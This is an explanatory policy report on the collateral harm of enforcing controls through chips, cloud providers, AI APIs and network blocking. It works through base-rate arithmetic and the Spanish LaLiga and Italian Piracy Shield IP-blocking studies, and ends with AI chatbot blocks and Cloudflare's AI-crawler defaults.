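# Collateral harm from enforcing AI controls through chips, clouds, APIs and networks

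## Why do controls on shared infrastructure hit people they were not aimed at?

A government can enforce a rule on artificial intelligence (AI) by pursuing the people who break it or by acting through the companies whose services those people need. These companies include chip sellers, cloud providers, companies that offer AI models over the internet and firms that carry internet traffic. Each runs a shared infrastructure layer, a service on which many unrelated users depend and where one decision can cut off some or all of them. A control at such a layer can stop a lawbreaker whom no court could easily reach, but it can also cause collateral harm, meaning loss of access, delay, cost or exposure for people whom nobody set out to restrict. Internet blocking and economic sanctions have caused this kind of harm for decades, and AI controls now rely on much the same mechanisms.

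### The four layers

Chips come first in the chain. Large AI models train and run on thousands of specialised processors, which few companies sell. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, a data release from the research group Epoch AI, covers five major vendors: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. A seller knows the buyer, the destination, and the type and number of chips ordered, but does not see what the buyer computes with them. It can refuse the sale, but it has little control after delivery. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that whoever holds a chip decides who else may use it.

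Rules at this layer therefore rely on facts about the buyer. One example is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. It requires exporters and data centres to check whether their customers' direct or indirect owners are in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for companies that have US headquarters or a US parent. The agency is concerned about diversion, the resale or rerouting of chips to forbidden users. It cannot observe diversion in advance, so it uses the destination country as a proxy attribute, a visible feature that stands in for the one the rule is about.

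Cloud providers buy most of these chips and rent out time on them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

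A cloud provider can see much more of what its customers do than a chip seller can. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) reviewed providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers. Providers already collect names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses, though customers can fake much of this. They also record which machines a customer rents and for how long, which is very hard to fake, and they monitor power draw and the traffic between machines. By design, they normally cannot read the customer's code or data. A provider can therefore close an account, limit its machines or halt a job, but it cannot tell which AI model a job is running. If a company runs one forbidden model among forty lawful products, the reliable way to stop that model is to cut off the whole company, including its lawful products.

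The November 2026 rule makes chip export licensing depend partly on who will use the chips through the cloud. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go into a data centre that gives companies from the embargoed countries or Macau more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP, the US measure of a chip's computing power, is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip seller must now ask about its customer's customers, and the data centre must ask who owns those customers. Checks on who a customer is, and sometimes on who is behind it, are called know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and banks have long been required to make them.

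At the model API layer, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run models and let customers send them requests through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program calls another. These companies can observe use more closely than operators at any other layer, because the text of every request and answer passes through their systems, along with account and payment details. They can refuse a single request, close an account or withdraw service from a whole country. Safety classifiers, automated systems that score requests or answers for risk and block or reroute the risky ones, do much of the screening of single requests. But many API customers are businesses with their own users, whom the provider may be unable to identify and who lose service when the business's account is closed.

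The last layer is the network, which includes internet service providers and content delivery networks (CDNs). Internet providers connect homes and offices. A CDN delivers websites from its own servers, often thousands of unrelated sites from the same internet protocol (IP) addresses. EFF, a digital-rights group, counts both among the internet's necessary services. An internet provider can see which IP address a subscriber contacts and usually the domain name, but encryption hides the page itself. The provider can block the address or the domain. A CDN often decrypts traffic on a website's behalf, so it can filter individual requests. It can also drop the website as a customer. Critics usually complain that intervention at this level is too coarse. *Should information flows be controlled by the Internet plumbers?* (2021), on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry of internet addresses,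 compares it to "turning off a water main to fix a dripping faucet".

One company may perform several of these functions. Google designs chips, rents out cloud machines and sells access to its models. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic, known for its models, entered the top ten cloud infrastructure companies in the third quarter of 2026. The function an operator is performing determines what it can see and switch off.

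### Why regulators choose these layers

Controls on shared infrastructure appeal to regulators because they can deal with a handful of companies, most of which have offices, assets and lawyers within their reach, instead of watching every AI developer in the world. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing hardware is particularly suited to regulation because large installations are hard to hide, their owners can shut people out, chips can be counted, and the supply chain runs through very few firms. Algorithms and published models have none of these properties, since a file, once downloaded, can be copied forever at almost no cost.

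Acting through a cloud provider can also be faster than taking legal action against a developer abroad, which may take years. The provider already has the physical and software controls to revoke an account and uses them routinely. Governments already rely on companies in other industries to enforce rules. Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers with airlines, which verify passengers' identities and deny boarding on a government's behalf, and with banks, which keep records and act against illicit transfers.

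They also argue that cloud providers could be a more precise instrument than chip export controls, because a provider can adjust access for each customer and need only look closely at the few who use enough computing power to build the most advanced models. The arithmetic below partly supports this claim. But the concentration that makes these layers convenient for enforcing controls also makes mistakes more harmful. If one of three dominant providers wrongly refuses a customer, that customer has few alternatives, and even fewer if all three screen customers against the same data.

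### Three routes to collateral harm

Sometimes the target shares an identifier with other people. When Spanish internet providers blocked between 4 and 20 IP addresses to stop pirate football streams, they disrupted more than 400,000 domains within an hour, according to *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, a study by OONI, a nonprofit that measures internet censorship. The providers may well have been right that these addresses carried pirate streams, but the same addresses also served many other sites.

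In other cases, a particular user is misjudged. For example, a cloud provider's monitoring software might mistake a university's climate simulation for the training of a large AI model and suspend it. Scientific computing sometimes runs on the same chips as AI, although Heim and colleagues expect that providers could usually tell the two apart. Rules based on proxy attributes, such as a buyer's country, misjudge some users even when applied correctly. A Brazilian hospital that wants advanced chips for its own use needs a licence because of what some other buyer in Brazil might do.

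An operator may also refuse more than the law requires, to avoid legal risk or the cost of checking. This is called overcompliance. For example, a bank may decline a charity's lawful transfer to a sanctioned country because the fee would not cover an hour of a lawyer's time. Protect the Stack, an advocacy statement on speech and internet infrastructure, argues that a company with no relationship to the speaker or the audience will find a takedown cheaper than a careful review. A speaker at the Internet Governance Forum's 2022 session *Infrastructure-Level Content Interventions and Human Rights* likewise said that intermediaries far from the content have little incentive to fight an overbroad request. Both arguments come from opponents of such interventions, and both rest on incentives rather than measurements. Still, the incentive is hard to deny, because an operator can be penalized for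 serving a prohibited customer, but when it refuses a lawful one, most of the harm falls on that customer.

A remedy for one of these causes may not help with another, so it matters which one is at work. A more accurate classifier would not have protected any of the Spanish websites, and it would not help a customer whom the operator refused without checking.

### What a one per cent error does

Misjudgement is the easiest route to quantify, and even a check that sounds accurate can flag far more lawful customers than targets. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 are targets, and runs a check that catches 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful customers. The check would flag 95 targets and 9,999 lawful customers.

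| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Lawful customers | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All customers | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Four terms describe the table. The base rate is the share of targets among everyone the control examines, here 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. The false positive rate is the share of lawful customers whom the control blocks: 9,999 of 999,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of everything blocked that was a real target: 95 of 10,094, or 0.94%. Underblocking is the failure to block targets, and here it amounts to the 5 who got through. (Its opposite, overblocking, is the blocking of lawful users, sites or requests along with the targets or instead of them.)

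So more than 99 of every 100 customers stopped are lawful, although the check is right about 99% of lawful customers. The two statements are consistent because lawful customers outnumber targets by nearly 10,000 to 1, and a small share of a huge group swamps a large share of a tiny one. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of targets caught and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

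A better detection rate hardly helps. If the check caught all 100 targets, precision would rise only to 0.99%. Precision depends mainly on the false positive rate. For half of those stopped to be targets, the check could flag no more than 95 of the 999,900 lawful customers, a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,500, which is roughly a hundredth of the rate in the example.

The other way to raise precision is to examine fewer people, which strengthens the argument for cloud controls. Suppose the provider first excludes customers who use too little computing power to matter, leaving 10,000 customers, including all 100 targets. The same check now stops 95 targets and 99 lawful customers, and precision rises to 49%. But the targets may not all stay in the smaller group. Money launderers break large transfers into small ones to stay below reporting thresholds, and Heim and colleagues expect AI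 developers with a motive to hide to disguise their work in similar ways or split it among several providers. Targets who stay under the threshold are never checked, so the gain in precision comes with more underblocking.

Heim and colleagues cite research in which software sorted AI jobs by type of model with 95% accuracy, using only the kind of technical data that providers can collect. They doubt that this accuracy would carry over to real data centres, where hardware and software vary far more than in the experiments. They also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when each false alarm could lead to a report to a regulator. The 95% is the share of all jobs that the software labelled correctly, so it does not give the false positive rate, which is how often the software would mistake a lawful job for a forbidden one.

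### How often, out of what?

A count of people or sites wrongly blocked means little without the number that the control could have blocked, and the choice of that denominator can greatly change the result. Suppose a safety classifier wrongly blocks 1 in every 1,000 lawful requests, and a customer sends 100 lawful requests a day. The false positive rate is 0.1% per request, but the customer has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block on any given day and about a 95% chance over a month. The provider can therefore truthfully report that 99.9% of lawful requests go through, even though it wrongly blocks nearly all customers who send this many requests at least once a month.

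This calculation assumes that errors are spread randomly across users, which they seldom are. A classifier built to detect biological weapons work will wrongly flag virologists every week but novelists hardly ever. An error rate averaged over all requests hides this heavy burden on a small group. The informative rate is the share of virologists' requests that are wrongly flagged.

The natural unit for measuring collateral harm depends on the layer. Studies of network blocking tend to count domains, which gives an abandoned blog the same weight as a hospital's booking page. Counting sessions or visitors would weight them by use. The natural unit is customers for identity checks, transactions or their value for sanctions, and orders or licence applications for export controls. Counting licence applications leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal.

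Comparing percentages across layers does not show which layer's controls do the most collateral harm. Suppose one control makes 5% of domains unreachable for two hours, another rejects 0.1% of requests, which users can rephrase and resend, and a third delays 1% of chip orders by six months. These figures count different things and cannot be converted into one another, and the harms differ in how long they last and what the victims can do about them. Comparisons are sound within a layer, between two versions of a control whose percentages share a denominator.

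## How often does blocking IP addresses and domains cut off the wrong sites?

The collateral harm from internet blocking is unusually easy to measure, because anyone with a connection inside a country can test which sites load there. Blocking one IP address may cut off no lawful sites or tens of thousands, depending mostly on how many sites share that address.

### How a browser reaches a site

When someone types example.org into a browser, the browser first asks a resolver, a server that the user's internet provider usually runs, for the site's IP address. The resolver looks the name up in the domain name system (DNS) and returns one or more addresses. The browser contacts one of them, and the two machines open a connection by exchanging three short messages, called the TCP handshake. They then set up encryption using a protocol called TLS. The browser's first message in this step normally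 includes the site's name in readable form, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). The server replies with a certificate showing its right to that name. The browser then requests the page, and from that point the internet provider sees encrypted data.

A provider can interfere at each step. At the lookup, its resolver can withhold the answer or return a false one, often the address of a page that announces the block. This blocks one domain without affecting other sites on the same server, but a user can avoid it by choosing a different resolver. At the connection, the provider's routers can drop everything sent to an IP address. Changing resolvers doesn't avoid this block, which also cuts off every other site at that address. At the encryption step, the provider can read the SNI field and cut only the connections that name a forbidden site. This is as narrow as a DNS block, but a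 newer technique, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name. A provider can also answer in the server's place with its own certificate, which a browser will normally reject.

The SNI field also lets one address serve thousands of sites, because the browser sends the name of the site and the server uses it to choose the right one. Companies have good reason to share addresses, since those in the older IPv4 format have become scarce and expensive. Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, found that fewer than 0.2% of domains ending in .com, .net or .org have an IPv4 address to themselves. Even among the million most popular domains, only 9% do. The ten most crowded addresses, which belong to Squarespace, Amazon, Google Cloud and Wix, serve more than 80 million domains, according to Van der Sar's *Study*, an article on the news site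 TorrentFreak. Sharing has also increased. The proportion of addresses in the data that carried 80% of the domains fell from 0.9% in 2015 to 0.2% in 2024.

One of the paper's four authors works for Cloudflare, and another used to. Cloudflare is a large CDN that address blocks have repeatedly hit. But the domain counts come from a public DNS archive and the authors' own lookups, which others can repeat.

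Users also share addresses, because offices and internet providers often put many people behind one public address. Habib and colleagues studied Cloudflare's traffic from 198 countries and found that 5% of user addresses sent 55% of non-abusive web requests. A website that bans one of these busy addresses because of one visitor may block everyone in an office building.

### Spain's football blocks

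In December 2024 a commercial court in Barcelona ordered Spanish internet providers to block IP addresses that carry pirate streams of LaLiga, the country's top football league. The blocks began in February 2025. They cover around 3,000 addresses every weekend by the league's count, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare wants to fix Spain’s blocking of illegal football streams*. Camiña (2026), in *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*, reported for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that the blocks resumed with the new season.

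OONI investigated which addresses the providers blocked and which domains depended on them. To find the blocked addresses, it used tests that volunteers run on their own connections with an app, which tries to reach a list of websites and records whether each TCP handshake succeeds. OONI grouped the results from 1 January to 1 June 2026 by address, provider and hour, and compared them with the same tests from Frankfurt. It counted an address as blocked on a provider's network in a given hour if there were at least two attempts and more than 90% failed. The address also had to have more than five tests from Frankfurt with a failure rate below 1%, which ruled out servers that were down.

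One network, Digi Mobil, showed a second sign of interference. Equipment on the network answered in place of the real server and presented a certificate for "core1.netops.test". No genuine site would use this certificate, so seeing it once was enough to prove interference.

To find the affected domains, OONI looked up the addresses of 9.2 million domains four times a day and compared them with the blocked addresses. It labelled a domain "fully blocked" in a given hour if all the addresses it used were on the blocked list, and "partially blocked" if only some were.

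The blocks affected 554,507 domains at some point during matches. OONI recorded 144 hours with more than 400,000 affected domains on Telefónica's network and 103 on Orange's, with a peak of 478,052 domains. Such an hour typically involved only 4 to 20 blocked addresses, so each address served at least 20,000 domains on average. The affected domains included those of several Amnesty International chapters, the Australian Senate, a court in Bergamo, the *Stanford Law Review* and the Linux Mint operating system. The blocks also hit some of the Amazon storage servers from which other companies' software loads files.

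OONI's counts for the four networks with the most affected domains show that the harm was spread very unevenly across hosting companies. The last column is calculated by division.

| Network | Affected domains | Blocked addresses | Domains per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 501,305 | 2,218 | 226 |
| Squarespace | 18,592 | 1 | 18,592 |
| Cloudflare London | 18,021 | 2 | 9,011 |
| Amazon | 11,647 | 4,286 | 2.7 |
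| All networks | 554,507 | 7,441 | 75 |

Cloudflare's main network held 90% of the affected domains but only 30% of the blocked addresses, while Amazon's held 2% of the domains and 58% of the addresses. According to OONI, this is because Cloudflare and Squarespace serve many sites from a small pool of shared addresses and use the domain name to direct each visitor to the right site, while Amazon mostly rents customers resources that have their own addresses.

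About a hundred addresses seem to have caused nearly all the harm, which skews these averages. OONI found 7,334 of the 7,441 addresses through the false certificate on Digi Mobil, and those hosted only 10,759 domains, or about 1.5 each. If OONI counted both groups in the same way, the other 107 addresses hosted about 544,000 domains, or 98% of the total.

### What the Spanish figures leave out

OONI makes a small error in giving the affected share as 5.8%, since 554,507 out of 9.2 million is 6.0%. Describing the list as "the internet's most popular domains" is a larger problem. Three of its sources are rankings of a million sites each, which together could supply at most about a third of it. Nearly all the rest must come from public logs of encryption certificates, which include sites of every size.

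The total counts each domain once, regardless of how many people in Spain visit it or whether a provider blocked it for one hour or a hundred. It also combines results from several providers, so a site that one provider's customers could not load may have worked for another's. The total includes the pirate sites that the court order targeted. For measurements before 4 May, when the DNS lookups began, OONI had to assume that each domain already had the addresses it had on that date.

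Partial blocking is less of a weakness than it sounds. OONI classed 92 of the 103 worst hours on Orange's network as full blocks and recorded no partial blocks on Vodafone España's. It sometimes labelled a block partial without testing the domain's other addresses, so in those cases the site may have been completely unreachable.

Other limitations make the count too low. OONI can detect a block only at addresses that host a site on its test lists, so the true number of blocked addresses may be much larger than the 4 to 20 per hour it found, and the others may also have hosted unrelated sites. The total also leaves out domains that were not on the list of 9.2 million. Cloudflare, which has an interest in the result, paid for part of the work, but OONI says it carried out the research independently and has published its data and the list of affected domains. The study is good evidence that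 blocking a few addresses made hundreds of thousands of domains unreachable, but it gives little indication of how many visits, sales or messages were lost.

### LaLiga's defence

LaLiga denies that the blocks are indiscriminate. Its *Official statement* (2025), issued in the first weeks of blocking, acknowledged that websites across Spain had been disrupted. The league said it had proof that every blocked address carried illegal streams "alongside legitimate material", and that Cloudflare had refused repeated requests to stop serving the pirates. It blamed Cloudflare, which it accused of using lawful customers as a "digital shield" for criminal ones.

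LaLiga's *The Committee on Economic Affairs, Trade and Digital Transformation* (2025) defends the blocks in more detail. It says that providers block only during matches, after the league has documented a stream, and that 38% of LaLiga piracy passed through Cloudflare as of May 2025. The consultancy Grant Thornton found that only 11% of warnings to technology companies led to the suspension of a stream. Some hosting companies and CDNs, including Akamai and Vercel, cooperate during matches, which the league says removes the need to block their addresses. The league reports a 60% fall in piracy over the 2024/25 season and says that it had received no legal complaints about the blocks. Jot Down Sport's *RECTIFICACIÓN de la Liga Nacional de Fútbol Profesional* (2026), a correction that the league's lawyers sent to the sports magazine in September 2026, says that no owner of a blocked domain had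 proved any harm.

Much of this is compatible with OONI's findings, since blocking an address that does host a pirate stream also blocks the other sites there. OONI largely agrees with the league on timing, finding that most providers imposed the blocks shortly before kick-off and lifted them soon after the match. The sites are unreachable whichever side is right about Cloudflare's conduct, because that dispute is about who should bear the blame.

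The lack of proven harm is limited evidence that the blocks were harmless, because those affected may not notice or sue. A charity in Argentina is unlikely to notice that its few readers in Spain could not load its site on Saturday evening, and a Spanish shop that does notice may find that a lawsuit would cost more than the sales it lost. LaLiga credits the fall in piracy to cooperation with hosting companies and joint efforts with other competitions, so the figure cannot be used to measure what the address blocks contributed. The league has also questioned OONI's methodology. In 2025 it told TorrentFreak, in a statement quoted by Van der Sar, that the blocks had no "collateral impact on legitimate services", but that claim is hard to reconcile with the league's own first statement.

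The courts have so far left the blocks in place. In March 2025 the Barcelona court dismissed challenges from Cloudflare and from RootedCON, a Spanish cybersecurity association, according to TorrentFreak's *Judge Confirms LaLiga’s Right to Block Cloudflare in Pursuit of IPTV Pirates*. On 27 November 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to hear RootedCON's appeal. The court found that the case lacked special constitutional significance and did not rule on whether the blocks were lawful or proportionate, according to Van der Sar's *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*.

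Earlier that month the blocks had also affected Telefónica, one of whose companies had obtained the original order together with LaLiga. Van der Sar's *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order* reports that the support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's internet service, became unreachable through several Spanish providers on a Saturday night and moved from Cloudflare to Amazon the next day. Telefónica could fix the problem this quickly because it noticed it at once and had the staff to move a website.

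### Italy's Piracy Shield

Italy blocks sites quickly and keeps them blocked for much longer. Under a 2023 law, copyright holders submit IP addresses and domain names, with evidence of illegal streaming, to Piracy Shield, a platform owned by the communications regulator AGCOM. Internet providers must block each entry within 30 minutes. Neither the providers nor AGCOM assesses the request beforehand. AGCOM does not publish the list, and at launch the platform had no procedure for having an entry removed.

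To study the effects, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues (*90th Minute*) had to reconstruct the list from a file leaked on GitHub. They checked its entries against two public lookup websites, one from AGCOM and one from an Italian internet provider. They found that by 4 June 2025 the platform had blocked 10,918 IP addresses and 42,654 domain names. AGCOM had since released more than half of the domain names, probably because the platform had reached a technical limit on how many it could hold, but only 152 (1.4%) of the IP addresses.

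Such long blocks are a problem because addresses change hands. When a customer leaves, a hosting company assigns the old address to somebody else, and many companies lease their addresses from others. Of the blocked addresses, at least 2,618 (24%) were on lease around the time of the block, and IPXO, a leasing broker, identified 330 more. Another 453 entered the leasing market only after the block, and all but two of these were still on the list. IPXO also traced 1,012 blocked addresses on its own marketplace. It had since leased 250 of them to different companies, which may not have known that they were paying for addresses that do not work in Italy.

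The team also probed the blocked addresses to see which were still in use, and 5,588 of 10,914 (51%) responded. The others may be abandoned or configured to ignore probes. A response does not show whether the pirate or a later customer now uses the address. Nearly half the list may currently block nothing, but an idle address can be assigned to a new customer at any time.

To find the lawful services affected, Sommese and colleagues searched the DNS records of about 262 million domains and another 1.8 billion names from certificate logs. They found 7,114 names that were not on the blocklist but relied on a blocked address or domain for their website, email or DNS service. Of these, 1,931 responded to web requests. The researchers inspected those by hand and judged 510 to be unrelated to streaming and 617 to be streaming sites. They could not classify the other 804, many of which showed only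 a placeholder or an error page.

Blocks on 131 IP addresses accounted for 508 of the 510 unrelated sites. Most belonged to small organisations outside Italy, such as hotels, restaurants and individual professionals. Nineteen Albanian websites shared one blocked address. An Italian marketing company had become unreachable in its own country. Three other Italian sites, belonging to a car mechanic, a nunnery and a missionary telehealth programme, had lost one of the two servers that supply their DNS records. They still worked, but a fault or an attack on the remaining server could take them offline.

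Beyond the cases still active in June 2025, the team found 7,742 domain names that the blocks had affected at some time since February 2024, and confirmed that 665 of them were unrelated to streaming. Domains stayed affected for about 320 days on average. Victims can struggle to work out what has happened. In May 2024, a Portuguese hosting company rented an address from the German provider Hetzner that had been on Italy's Piracy Shield blocklist since February. About 325 domain names came to depend on the address for DNS, and 169 of them also used it for email and web hosting. The company noticed a problem when it lost email contact with its Italian customers. It asked Hetzner for a new address without knowing that Piracy Shield was the cause, and the domains were on the new address after 16 days of disruption.

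Of the 10,918 IP addresses that Piracy Shield blocked, 131, or 1.2%, had at least one confirmed unrelated website. This is a minimum, because the researchers could not classify many sites and did not look for other services, such as databases, that computers reach directly by IP address. Even so, a very wide search found no lawful website on the large majority of the blocked addresses. Of the 1,127 live sites that the researchers could classify, 45% had nothing to do with streaming, but this is not the system's error rate, because they had already removed every name on the blocklist.

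### What separates narrow blocks from broad ones

Piracy Shield's two best-known failures do not appear in those totals. On 1 February 2024, less than a month after the platform began operating, providers blocked one Cloudflare IP address on its orders and cut Italy off from more than 40,000 websites. On 19 October 2024, a copyright holder submitted drive.usercontent.google.com, a domain that Google Drive and YouTube depend on, and both services failed across Italy for several hours. In 2022, Austrian courts had also ordered internet providers to block several Cloudflare IP addresses, along with a list of pirate domains. Austrians lost access to thousands of unrelated sites, according to Habib and colleagues.

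| Case | What providers blocked | What else became unreachable, wholly or partly |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, 2022 | Several Cloudflare addresses | Thousands of websites |
| Italy, February 2024 | One Cloudflare address | More than 40,000 websites |
| Italy, October 2024 | One Google domain name | Google Drive and YouTube |
| Italy, list as of June 2025 | 10,918 addresses over 16 months | 7,114 names, 510 of them confirmed as unrelated live sites |
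| Spain, typical match hour in 2026 | 4 to 20 addresses that OONI could observe | More than 400,000 domains |

The length of a blocklist is a poor guide to how many sites it wrongly cuts off. Blocking almost 11,000 addresses in Italy affected 7,114 domain names, while blocking a few in Spain affected more than 400,000. Differences in method cannot explain the gap, since the researchers in Italy searched some 200 times as many names as OONI did for Spain. Blocking a single Cloudflare address in February 2024 did several times more damage than the whole Italian list did in June 2025. In every case where many sites were affected, the blocked address or domain belonged to a company that uses it to serve many unrelated customers.

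Domain blocks are usually much narrower than IP address blocks. In June 2025 Piracy Shield was blocking more domain names than IP addresses, but the domain blocks accounted for only 2 of the 510 confirmed sites. Domain names can also be shared, though, as the Google incident showed. About 4% of all the names that Piracy Shield blocked were subdomains of ddns.net, a free service that lets anyone register a name of the form something.ddns.net. Piracy Shield blocked these subdomains individually, which spared the service's other users. Blocking ddns.net itself would have affected everyone who relied on it.

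Copyright holders still have practical reasons to ask for address blocks. Some pirate apps connect straight to a streaming server without looking up a domain name. Encrypted Client Hello was also cited in LaLiga's court case as an obstacle to blocking by name. A 2023 discussion paper from the European Union's intellectual property office, summarised by OONI, accepts that address blocking may sometimes be the only practical option. It recommends limiting each block to the live event and excluding addresses known to host many sites. Spain has followed only the first recommendation, and Italy has followed neither.

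How long a block lasts can matter as much as how many sites it affects. A site behind one of the heavily shared addresses was unreachable on Telefónica's network for roughly 144 hours over five months. Affected sites in Italy were blocked for an average of 320 days, or about 7,700 hours. Multiplying sites by hours gives about 58 million domain-hours on Telefónica's network and about 55 million for the 7,114 domain names in Italy. These estimates are crude and include pirate sites and dead pages, but they suggest that a long block on obscure addresses can prevent as much access as a short block on heavily shared ones, while attracting far less attention.

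France is sometimes cited as a careful example. It began blocking sports streams in 2022, and under its original system the regulator verified each report before providers acted, and every block had an end date. Sommese and colleagues note that there have been few complaints of collateral damage and think the end dates are probably the reason. Spain's experience casts some doubt on that explanation, because its blocks end with the match and there have still been many complaints. The regulator's check may have done more than the end dates to keep complaints low in France, or French orders may have avoided IP addresses shared by many sites. A low number of complaints is also a poor measure of harm, as the Portuguese company's experience shows. France has since passed a law that allows immediate blocking.

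A copyright holder or regulator could check how many sites an address block would affect before ordering it. OONI and the Twente team found the affected sites by matching addresses against DNS records, and much the same search beforehand would have identified the Squarespace address with more than 18,000 domains. Deciding what to do with such an address is harder, because if regulators always spare it, pirates have a strong reason to move there.

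## What has happened when AI services were filtered by networks or CDNs?

The best-known state actions against AI services each targeted a single chatbot, and the people they clearly harmed were that chatbot's lawful users. CDNs can be more selective because they filter individual requests, but they often have to guess who sent a request and why.

### DeepSeek in Italy, Grok in South-East Asia

On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data. The companies had told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, an answer the Garante (2025) called entirely unsatisfactory.

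Global Trade Alert's *Italy* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, describes this as a block from app stores and lists it as in force, with no revocation date. But DeepSeek itself seems to have withdrawn the app. CPO Magazine dates the withdrawal to 29 January, the day before the order, and *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the companies told the regulator they had removed it.

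Removing one app from a store does not affect other apps or unrelated services. But it stops new downloads for everyone in the country, including people who would have accepted the risk to their data. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, and an order against its companies does not cover the copies that others run.

A year later, three South-East Asian governments acted against Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. People had been using it to produce sexual images of women and children without consent, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026). Indonesia ordered a block on 10 January 2026 and kept it for about three weeks, according to Business Today (2026). Malaysia's communications regulator sent formal notices to X, Musk's social network, and to xAI on 3 and 8 January, then restricted access from 11 January, according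 to TechNode Global (2026). *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (Bernama, 2026) reports that the regulator lifted the restriction 12 days later, after X confirmed that it had added safeguards. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January, according to a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS (2026), and ContentAsia reported that it also relented.

The complaint concerned one function, but the blocks also cut off people who relied on Grok to answer questions, translate or write code. It is unclear how many such people there were, or what share of Grok's use in these countries was abusive, so nobody can say how precise the blocks were. xAI could have acted more narrowly, since a model provider can switch off or restrict a single feature. The steps that X reported to Indonesia included access restrictions aimed at misuse of the image generator.

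The regulators' best defence is that they tried asking before they blocked. Malaysia's regulator had sent two notices within a week, and RSIS notes that the existing safeguards depended largely on users reporting images after the fact. A short block may have been the quickest way to get the narrower fix, but X faced pressure from several governments at once, so the effect of any one block is hard to isolate. Indonesia has kept some leverage because its ministry restored access only conditionally, ANTARA reported.

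Grok was also hard for internet providers to block, because people could use it inside X as well as on its own website. A provider can block grok.com by name, but it cannot distinguish requests to Grok from the rest of a user's encrypted traffic to X. Stopping those requests requires either X's cooperation or a block on the whole social network. The orders covered Grok but not X.

### What an address block on an AI API would do

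If an AI company's API uses a CDN, it may share IP addresses with the CDN's other customers. Blocking those addresses could make the other customers' sites unreachable too, as happened in Spain with blocks aimed at pirated football streams. If the CDN then moved the API to new addresses, the API would be reachable again, but sites still using the old addresses would stay blocked until someone lifted the block.

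Blocking an AI company's IP addresses would not affect other sites if the company shares those addresses with no one. If it does share them, blocking its API's domain name instead would avoid harming the other sites, provided that only the AI company uses that name. Turkey's regulator once blocked b-cdn.net, a domain that the CDN company BunnyCDN used for its customers, and 14,000 websites became inaccessible, according to Ctrl blog, one of the sites affected.

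Even a block that stopped only traffic to the AI API would affect businesses that build on it. Suppose a clinic's booking software sends patients' messages to an AI model. If the software runs on a server in the blocking country, it stops working, and the clinic may see only an unexplained timeout. If the server is abroad, the software keeps working because its connection to the API doesn't cross the country's networks. A determined user can get around the block in the same way, by reaching the model through a foreign service, so the block could do the most harm to law-abiding firms that host their software at home.

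### How a CDN sorts its visitors

A CDN can identify which website each request is for, so it can block a visitor from one site without affecting other sites. Telling visitors apart is harder. A well-behaved crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, gives its name in a field called the user agent. Anyone can copy that name, so the CDN also checks whether the request comes from the operator's known addresses or carries the operator's cryptographic signature. For programs that do not identify themselves, the CDN relies on clues, such as how fast the requests arrive and whether their technical details match those of a real browser.

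Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) explains that the company treats a bot as "verified" if its operator is honest about its identity and does not abuse the access this brings. Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. It also sorts AI bots by purpose: search bots build an index, training bots collect material for models, and agents fetch pages or carry out tasks for a particular person. Cloudflare's documentation page *Block AI Bots* says the company's original block on training bots covered verified ones and "a number of unverified bots that behave similarly".

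A crawler's purpose is harder to establish than its identity, because purpose depends on how the operator uses the pages it collects. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training. A site that blocks the crawler to keep its pages out of AI models may therefore disappear from search results. Blocking a crawler name shared by both uses causes much the same problem as blocking a shared IP address.

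### Cloudflare's changing defaults

Website owners have good reasons to want a filter. For decades they let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent back visitors, who saw adverts or bought subscriptions. AI companies use the pages to answer questions in their own apps, and their training crawlers typically bring sites much less traffic. IT-Online cites a Cloudflare study in which Google crawled a site about 14 times for each visitor it referred, a better ratio than that of AI companies. Owners can put instructions for crawlers in a public file called robots.txt, but a crawler can ignore them.

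On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid for content. More than 20% of web domains use its network. It also launched a marketplace where crawlers could pay for access, which gave it a commercial interest in blocking them. By September, more than 3.8 million domains used a Cloudflare service that added a request not to train AI on their content to their robots.txt files (Cloudflare, 2025).

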